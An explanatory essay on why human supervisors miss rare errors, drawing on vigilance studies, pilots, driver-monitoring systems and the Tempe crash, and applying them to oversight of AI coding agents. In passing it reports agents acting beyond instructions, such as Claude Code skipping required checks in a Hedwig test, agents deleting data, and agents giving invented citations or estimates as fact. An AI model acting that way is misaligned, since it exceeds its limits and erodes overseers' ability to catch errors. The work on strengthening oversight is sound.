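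Expertise also helps people understand what they see when they check an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that regular use of agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them, and that people who start out with agents may never acquire those skills. It cites evidence of skill loss and less critical thinking among regular users of AI. If this is right, a developer could check as often as before and still catch fewer errors each year.

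Coding agents aren't constantly reliable as the 1993 study defined it, because they handle some jobs much better than others. But the participants who did well used a routine that got noticeably worse in every other ten-minute period, whereas a developer may see weeks of good work before an agent visibly fails. Running several agents also recreates the study's competing tasks, because each agent distracts the developer from the others.

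### Why people miss rare targets

Someone reviewing finished code can study it for as long as they like. Radiologists and baggage screeners work this way too, and they still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one or two pictures in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also raised fewer false alarms, a sign that they had become less willing to say a tool was there.

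The same thing happens to specialists. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study in which radiologists read 100 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also added the same cases to a hospital's normal work, spread over many months so that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than double the share they missed when half the cases showed cancer. Since the images were the same, the difference came from how the radiologists read them.

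People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People thus seem to track how often each kind of target appears. By analogy, a reviewer who regularly catches an agent's failed tests could still overlook a leaked password, because such leaks almost never happen.

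People appear to miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner, as Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Some misses are slips, in which people answer "nothing there" out of habit and would correct themselves if they could. Asking a different question can reduce misses. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* had participants pick out the object most similar to the target in every picture, whether or not the target was there. They missed far fewer rare targets, presumably because they had to examine the whole picture to answer.

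In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this problem, so reminding yourself that a rare target is important isn't enough. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved detection, and these also led to more false alarms.

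This research fits permission prompts and code review better than Mackworth's clock does, because prompts and pull requests wait for the reviewer. It also helps explain why Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command, caught a much smaller share than Yan's participants, who met overreach in more than a third of requests. Unlike a screener looking for knives, a code reviewer often doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for, which makes the reviewer's job harder in that respect.

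### When is a check worth making?

In Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, Wolfe calls giving up a search early when targets are rare "terribly adaptive behavior". An animal that never finds berries in a place should stop looking there. A developer who checks an agent less after a hundred good results may likewise be using her time well.

The rule for deciding when to read code applies to any check: it is worth making if it costs less than *p* × *d* × *L*, the chance of an error times the chance of spotting it times the loss avoided. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its results, a check reveals half of the mistakes, and each one caught saves 100 minutes of repairs:

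0.01 × 0.5 × 100 minutes = 0.5 minutes

Checking a result is worthwhile if it takes 20 seconds, but not if it takes two minutes. If the agent improves until only one result in a thousand is wrong, a check saves only three seconds on average, so even the 20-second check is no longer worthwhile.

The vigilance decrement may partly be a sensible adjustment. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, discussed in *The vigilance decrement*, suggests that people start a watch expecting too many signals, then report fewer to match how often signals really occur. But if missing a signal is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, a watcher should report many more doubtful cases than matching that rate would allow.

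The formula is sound, but people can easily put the wrong numbers into it. Nobody tells the developer that *p* is 1%, so she has to estimate it from the errors she notices. If she makes the 20-second check on every result, she notices only half the errors, or one in 200 results. Taking this as the error rate, she concludes that a check is worth

0.005 × 0.5 × 100 minutes = 0.25 minutes

She values the 20-second check at 15 seconds, so she stops making it, even though its true value is 30 seconds. After that she finds no errors by checking, and errors that nobody notices don't raise her estimate of *p*, so she has no reason to start again.

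She could reach the same point through luck. Each careful check has a 0.5% chance of turning up an error, so about 61% of developers in her position would find none in 100 checks (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

In principle, she can correct the estimate by dividing the rate at which she finds errors by *d*, the share of errors she notices. If she notices half of all errors, finding one in 200 results implies a true rate of 1%. But she can't work out *d* from her records, so she would need a test with planted errors.

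Some errors are obvious without a check, such as a crash on the checkout page, and these raise the estimate of *p* even when nobody is checking. But a developer who learns only from crashes learns only how often the agent fails visibly, and checks are most useful for catching the failures that aren't visible.

Experience can also mislead people about *L*. Suppose 99 out of 100 errors take ten minutes each to repair and the other takes 150 hours, perhaps because the agent deleted customer records. The average repair takes about 100 minutes, but a developer who has seen ten errors has a 90% chance of having seen only ten-minute ones. If she uses ten minutes for *L*, a check will seem worth three seconds of her time instead of 30.

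Even if a developer has accurate numbers, someone else may bear the harm from an error she doesn't catch. If an agent exposes the addresses of the shop's customers, she has saved the 20 seconds of checking, but the customers bear much of the harm. Looking less can therefore be rational for her and bad for everyone else.

### How much checking is enough?

Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected to how researchers had diagnosed complacency. They argued that a missed failure doesn't show that a person checked too little, because someone with several displays can't watch them all at once, and even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. Researchers need to work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked. A person is complacent if they check less often than that, and overly sceptical if they check more often.

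This is a serious objection to the 1993 experiment, which measured missed failures and not how often people looked. The participants whose machine had constant reliability may have been right to concentrate on steering and fuel. The large difference between the groups still shows that reliability patterns change how people monitor, but it doesn't show which group divided its attention better.

Bahner and colleagues' experiment partly answers the objection. They determined which information a person needed to verify the automatic aid's diagnosis, then recorded how much of it each participant looked at. Participants who accepted a diagnosis without looking at what could disprove it had checked too little to verify it, even if it was correct. The experiment doesn't show whether full verification was always worth the time, which depends on *p*, *d* and *L*.

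The same distinction applies to agents. A developer who runs as many agents as she can respond to has no time left to watch them work. If she misses a dangerous command, she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could, and her mistake was starting so many agents on work that needed watching.

### What do pilots look at and think about?

Airline pilots seem well placed to monitor automation. They train for years, share the cockpit with a colleague and are on board if something goes wrong. Researchers have also studied experts supervising automation more thoroughly in aviation than in any other field.

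In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight that included awkward events involving the automation. The pilots looked at basic information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indicators of what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify settings they had just selected or to notice when the automation changed mode on its own. Some looked at a mode indicator without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

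Gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation contributed to these failures, along with lack of attention. Checking the altitude is reasonable, because altitude is what matters in the end. But a pilot who checks only the altitude may not notice a wrong mode until the aircraft has started to do the wrong thing. Developers who look at the finished page and skip the log take a similar risk.

Eye tracking can't show what pilots are thinking, so for *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) prompted 18 airline pilots to report their thoughts as they flew a 747-400 simulator with two levels of automation. With more automation, the pilots thought less about the task at hand (27% of reports, down from 50%) and more about the flight as a whole, such as planning ahead (56%, up from 29%). Unrelated thoughts made up the remaining 17% with more automation and 21% with less, so the extra automation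 didn't obviously make their minds wander.

How the flight was going mattered more. When all was going to plan, 21% of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when things were going badly. The share peaked at 25% when they weren't interacting with the automation. Pilots used much of the time automation freed up for useful thinking, but their attention drifted when nothing seemed to need it.

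*Vigilance Impossible* (2015), a second study by the same researchers, found that pilots' monitoring, unlike performance on the clock test, did not decline steadily over long periods. Pilots missed things when other tasks interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered a great deal, often at moments when this would do little harm. But when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway, and they missed things.

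A developer can also choose when to watch, for example by looking away while an agent waits for a long test. This is sensible, but an agent's dangerous moments are harder to predict than those of a flight, where the pilot knows when the descent begins. For example, nobody knows in advance that an agent will respond to a failed test by deleting the database.

### What have airlines done about it?

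Airlines use assigned roles, procedures and training to keep pilots attentive. One pilot flies and the other monitors, a role once called "pilot not flying". The monitoring pilot cross-checks settings, and procedures require pilots to call out certain changes aloud. Checklists set the moments when both must look. In the United States, a rule bans conversation and tasks unrelated to safety during critical phases of flight, including most flying below 10,000 feet. Pilots also regularly practise handling failures in simulators, since they rarely experience them in reliable aircraft.

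These measures help only when crews follow them. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), observers sat in the cockpit during 60 ordinary airline flights and recorded 899 deviations from correct procedure, about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were failures of monitoring, which is supposed to catch mistakes. Most of the deviations did no harm, but crews caught only a minority of them.

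A 1994 US National Transportation Safety Board study also found lapses in monitoring in serious accidents. In 31 of the 37 accidents it examined, all involving flight crew error, crew members had failed to adequately monitor or challenge a colleague. The study doesn't show how often such lapses lead to accidents, because it didn't include the many flights in which they had no consequences.

Airline flying has nevertheless become extremely safe. Better aircraft, independent warning systems and air traffic control have all contributed, so we can't tell from the accident rate how much the monitoring pilot adds. But airline flying shows that a system with fallible human monitors can be safe, provided it has other ways to catch mistakes.

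Few users of coding agents have similar arrangements. They usually work without a second person assigned to monitor, and nobody makes them practise responding to an agent's failures. Pilots also often have more time to respond than drivers supervising a car, while an agent can delete a folder in less than a second.

### Do these effects appear with AI agents?

*Looks Fine to Me* reports the best direct test so far, a controlled experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

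Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, or 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the other defects.

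None of the three classic effects fully explains this result. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so flawed code wasn't rare, and participants had no second agent or unrelated job competing for their attention. Some made only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Hidden defects can be hard to catch even for people who are trying, and rarity or competing work would probably make them harder to catch.

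After a visible failure, a single correct task may be enough for complacency to set in. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, however. The two counts also add up to 13 catches, while the study's overall rate for defects after a visible failure implies 14. If the missing catch belonged to the smaller group, its rate would be 18% instead of 9%.

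Overall, participants caught hidden defects at a rate of about 40% both before and after a visible failure. A failure may sharpen attention briefly, but these data don't show a lasting effect. In earlier interviews for the same study, one user recalled that a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

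Feedback may have had a longer-lasting effect than alarm. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Every participant got the feedback and had also had more practice by the second round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

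Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these are small groups. Experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference. The apparent benefit of programming skill is compatible with the older finding that experts become complacent too, because an expert can look less often and still understand more when they do.

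The study also suggests that software will struggle to detect poor oversight. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. Participants spent more of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%), so a tool that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention would have flagged some of the most careful people.

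No published experiment appears to have repeated the 1993 complacency study with coding agents. Researchers could give every participant the same hidden defects, vary how often the agent had failed beforehand, and give half the participants a second agent to supervise. If the older findings carry over, people with a consistently good agent and a second one to supervise should miss the most defects. If they miss no more than the others, the main problem is that the defects are hard to recognise, and looking more often would help little.

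## What happened when drivers were asked to supervise their cars?

Drivers are probably the largest group of people who supervise a machine that seldom fails. In a car with *partial automation*, the system steers within the lane and adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, while the driver must watch the road and take over if anything goes wrong. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist all work this way. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

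Drivers supervising their cars can stop the machine at any moment but rarely need to, much like someone using a coding agent on auto-approve. Unlike pilots, most of them have no special training in monitoring. Researchers have also recorded these drivers with in-car cameras for weeks at a time, but nobody appears to have done a similar study of people who use agents.

### Where do Tesla drivers look?

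Researchers at MIT recorded where Tesla owners looked just before and after they switched off Autopilot on the highway. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 such moments, none of them emergencies. Pnina Gershon, one of the researchers, said that drivers took longer glances away from the road with Autopilot on, and cited anecdotal evidence that they looked at their phones (CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot*).

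Some headlines turned this into a claim that all Tesla drivers become inattentive. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) rightly objected. A driver who looks away for longer may be checking the map. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of Autopilot, because people often take over before doing something that needs attention, such as leaving the highway. They may then watch the road more closely than they would in ordinary manual driving.

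### What changes after a month?

In a 2020 study, the IIHS and MIT also lent cars for four weeks to 20 volunteers (Work Truck's *Drivers Using Vehicle Safety Assistance Tech Lose Focus on the Road*, 2020) and filmed them. At first, the drivers showed signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, about equally often with and without automation (IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*). After a month, those with Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show these signs while using it as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when driving manually, according to lead author Ian Reagan in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020).

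Drivers rarely take both hands off the wheel, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. In a later study, they did so for less than 1% of their time on highways. The Pilot Assist results also came from only ten people.

The later study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), repeated the analysis with 29 drivers in three groups, comparing each driver's first two weeks with the last two. In two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel in the second half of the month. The third group was highly distracted from the beginning. Its members spent more than 30% of their time with Pilot Assist on other tasks, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

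The third group's cars had the most insistent warnings. Volvo had updated the software so that the symbol telling drivers to steer turned from amber to red and the tones grew more urgent. But the researchers had also briefed the first two groups mainly on what the system could and couldn't do, and the third on its benefits. They recruited the third group with a different commuting requirement. With only nine people in that group, one or two heavy phone users could account for much of the difference. Reagan said the team couldn't tell whether the software changes had played a part.

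In *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, drivers were at first more attentive to their surroundings with partial automation than without it. After six to eight weeks of practice, they were significantly less attentive, though only on the simpler highway. Recordings of their brain activity showed no sign that automation had made them less engaged. They also used the automation less when driving was more demanding, so they seem to have relaxed partly because the road was easier and not only out of habit.

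There is nevertheless good evidence that drivers pay less attention to the road when they use partial automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, cites studies published between 2019 and 2025 in which these drivers handled devices more or looked away for longer (NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026)).

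### The crash in Tempe

The owners in these studies were driving for their own purposes, but Uber's test drivers were paid to watch. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car, the driver and the company had done.

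The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded its record of her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing its path. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point before braking hard, in case it was a false alarm or the driver took over. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement in Volvo's simulations.

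The driver had a television programme streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Transport Topics reported testimony that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

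She was experienced and wasn't tired. She had completed three weeks of training, which included practice with dummies that stepped into the road, and had driven this route 73 times with the automation on. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On an earlier pass through the same stretch that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

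Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used video from driver-facing cameras to identify 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors seldom watched these recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's videos. If she had behaved the same way on earlier trips, a single recording could have revealed it.

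Uber had also removed the second person from the car about five months before the crash. Until then, one employee had watched the road while another noted unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made the notes easier to enter, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The job now required the driver to look away from the road occasionally, and no colleague was there to notice if she looked away for other reasons.

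When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. But by the time of its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so there was little evidence of how the changes would work elsewhere.

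### What did drivers learn from the alerts?

Privately owned cars first monitored drivers' attention through the steering wheel. A sensor measured whether the driver was applying a slight turning force, and the car displayed an alert if it detected none for too long. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) examined how people adapt to such alerts. They followed 14 drivers with no experience of partial automation for a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles.

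An alert began with a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added tones, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
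| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel. They let the first alert appear more often but responded before the tones began. By the fourth week, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In 3% of alerts, they nudged the wheel with a knee or another body part instead of a hand. Over the month, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

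Mueller and colleagues conclude that people who learn a safeguard's limits this quickly should also adapt to a stricter one. The fall in lockouts supports this, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. But Tesla's safeguard trained people to move the wheel, which they could do without looking at the road. It also alerted some drivers who were complying. In about half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it firmly enough for the sensor.

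Carmakers have since added cameras that track the driver's head and eyes. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a wheel sensor better than a wheel sensor alone. But the agency's investigation of two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise in hands-free mode shows that a driver can also meet a camera's requirements without paying attention.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car that another driver had just swerved to avoid. In the last five seconds, as the Ford covered more than 160 metres, its driver alternated between looking at the dashboard screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). The glances at the road were too short to take in the hazard, but each one reset the timer that would have triggered an alert.

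In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash, yet she didn't brake. She was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a stand-in look at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The driver was also impaired and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so a better camera might not have prevented the crash.

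To earn top scores from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates car safety, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. Ford's system waited five. The car must also add up shorter glances and detect when they total ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so this rule could well have produced an extra warning. He might have ignored it, since Ford's system had already alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, after longer glances away, and he had gone back to the screen both times.

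The European Union has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers since 2024, and has required them in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, require monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations addressed to it, and pointed out that one of the drivers had been impaired by alcohol (Shepardson, for Reuters).

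Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into crashes of Teslas with driver assistance systems, including one in June 2026 in which a car struck a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman (The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026)). In September, a member of Congress urged the agency to act against misuse of Tesla's systems, including by drivers who fall asleep (Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)).

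Reported crashes can't show which company's driver monitoring works best, because a company that doesn't look for crashes can appear to have very few. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the incidents that carmakers reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, but its cars automatically send the company data that reveal many crashes. Ford learned of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes days or weeks later, from a message-board post and an NTSB inquiry.

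### What if nobody watches?

Waymo and other operators of driverless taxis have removed the person who watches the road. When a car can't resolve a situation, it contacts a remote helper. Waymo's helpers give advice but don't drive, and only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car after a crash or safety incident (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

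Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* that it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time in February 2026, including that special team, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one helper for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. By the fan-out rule, one person could serve 43 cars only if each needed help no more than about 2% of the time. The fleet drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour a helper was on duty.

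China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but has since loosened the rule (Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*). The ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of how much help the cars need, since regulators may require more operators than necessary.

The number of calls for help would be more useful, but when US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often people intervened, they wouldn't say (Hawkins, *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene*, 2026). Only Tesla said its remote operators could take control of a car. Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

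Remote helpers can also make mistakes. All the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office argues that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. A helper who joins partway through has to understand the situation quickly, like a developer whose agent has been working alone for an hour.

### How far does the comparison with agents hold?

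The clearest difference between supervising a car and supervising an agent is time. The Tempe driver needed to react within four seconds, whereas an agent that stops at a permission prompt will wait for hours. Developers can also undo many of an agent's mistakes, unlike a fatal crash, by restoring an earlier version of the code. Driving studies are therefore a poor guide to how well people review a pull request. They are more relevant to what happens when someone is supposed to watch an agent that acts without asking, especially one that can send messages, spend money or delete data that has no backup.

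The stakes also differ. Drivers supervising their cars risk their own lives, yet some still watch their phones. An agent's mistake often harms someone other than its user, so there is little reason to expect users to watch agents more closely than drivers watch the road.

Drivers also have a much better view than people using agents do. They see the same road the car is responding to, and most can recognise a stationary vehicle at once without knowing anything about the software. An agent's user may see only a summary the agent wrote, or a stream of commands whose effects aren't visible. A user who watched an agent as closely as a driver watches the road would therefore still be likely to catch less.

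This also limits how much cameras could help people who supervise agents. A car's camera can check whether the driver is facing the windscreen, where danger will appear, but a developer might need to look at the code, the log, the running program or a customer's message. An alert that required a click every few minutes would probably work like Tesla's steering-wheel sensor, and users would learn to click without paying attention.

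Automatic safeguards offer a closer parallel. The IIHS found that partial automation in certain BMW and Nissan cars brought no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking, which acts even if the driver isn't looking. The system's steadier driving could have offset the effects of distraction, so this doesn't prove that distraction made the cars more dangerous. But it fits the results of Anthropic's planted test, in which an automated check stopped most of the dangerous commands that people approved. Uber, by contrast, disabled Volvo's emergency braking and left the driver to catch whatever its own software missed.

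Remote help resembles the way agents work in auto mode, which calls a person only after the automated check has blocked several actions. In both arrangements, the machine must detect trouble and then stop safely. Arizona requires companies that test cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars can reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the driving system fails. Stopping is easier for an agent than for a car in the middle lane, though an agent that halts halfway through moving a database can leave customers without a working shop. Detecting trouble is harder than stopping. The car in Tempe tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it registered an emergency, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may finish the job without detecting a problem.

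## Which review tools make limited attention catch more?

An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake won't call for help, so its designers must decide when to bring in a person and what to show them. People start approving without reading if the agent asks too often, but an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows if it asks too rarely. Of the eight people who supervised commercial agents for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

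Current agents and prototypes offer several ways round the problem:

| Design | What the user sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The steps the agent proposes | Before work starts |
| Milestone check-in | The work since the last check | At chosen points during the run |
| Notification or task inbox | Which agents have finished or need an answer | When an agent stops |
| Summary with evidence | The agent's account, with test results, screenshots or a recording | At the end |
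| Undo or checkpoint | An earlier version of the files | After the user finds a mistake |
| Second AI reviewer | Problems that another model found | Usually before a merge |

A review tool can help people catch more errors, save them time, or limit the damage from errors they catch late. People liking a tool is weaker evidence that it helps, because they can feel in control without stopping more mistakes, as in Yan's experiment.

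### How often should an agent check in?

A plan is easy to correct because the agent hasn't done anything yet, and users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. But an agent can follow a good plan badly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites research by He and colleagues in which taking part in planning did not help people trust an agent appropriately. In one of the paper's own experiments, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

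Zhou and colleagues worked out where to put check-ins during a task. They noticed that people who supervise agents tend to check the result, look for the first wrong step, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. Their model uses the time needed for checking, searching and redoing, and the chance that each step is right, to find the check-in points that minimise the total expected time.

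Suppose an agent takes 16 steps of ten seconds each and goes wrong at step 3. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 3 to 16, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 8, the agent redoes only steps 3 to 8, which takes 60 seconds. The extra check saves 80 seconds, minus the time the user spends on it. If the agent goes wrong at step 14 instead, the extra check saves nothing.

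In an experiment that fits this pattern, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They worked both with the model's check-ins and with a single check at the end. The check-ins cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to consider. Most participants (81%) preferred the check-ins.

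The model leaves out the chance that a person looks at a mistake and misses it. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had more reason to look carefully than most users do.

The savings also depend on how often the agent fails. The cooking agent was set to get each step right 93% of the time, so it would complete 16 steps without a mistake in about 31% of runs. At 99% per step, it would do so in 85% of runs, and fewer check-ins would be worth the interruption. People judged poorly when to check. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few check-ins, although the agent often failed at it.

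### Can an agent learn when to ask?

In *Hedwig* (2026), Shukla, Feng and Wang describe a prototype coding agent that learns from each developer when to ask. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get past review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

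When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as never changing the settings of the live system. A small statistical model then scores the action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In a demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead and appeared only in the summary at the end. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig flagged them for the developer to inspect after the run. Hedwig stopped and asked the developer about actions scoring below 0.20, with a short explanation.

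The middle band delays review, since the agent keeps working and the developer learns where to look later. Each answer the developer gives also adjusts the scoring. If the online shop's developer refuses three changes to the payment code, Hedwig becomes more likely to ask about that code, while five approvals for a file of helper functions make it less likely to ask about that file. She can also withdraw trust from one kind of change without resetting the rest.

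Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks involving 11 file changes. They invented a cautious and a permissive developer and trained Hedwig on 20 decisions from each. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. A separate Claude model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes and the permissive one none.

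For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times and covered all four changes. Claude Code asked twice and made two changes without the checks its instructions required. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. These counts exclude Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which appear regardless of the developer's preferences.

These results come from a single run of each set-up, with no real developers. They suggest that Hedwig can request human input at sensible moments, but the person must still notice the problem. By the paper's definition, training on the cautious developer's decisions made risky kinds of change count more towards automatic approval, and training on the permissive developer's decisions made them count less. This is the reverse of what one would expect, though the paper's description may have the signs the wrong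 way round.

A more basic weakness of learning from approvals is that developers may approve actions without reading them. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins once they approve at least 90% of actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a typical user would pass that threshold even if they approved carelessly. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes and keeps some checks on security-sensitive files, which should limit the damage. Reducing check-ins only after a developer had caught some planted errors would be safer still.

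### Do better displays help people find mistakes?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three experiments with Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

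The second experiment tried out three shorter displays. Participants examined finished work and decided whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

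The checklist did best overall, but participants found more wrong answers per minute of reading with the linked text. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks and the recorded times include thinking aloud. The flowchart's poor result still fits what participants said, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps but hid mistakes within them.

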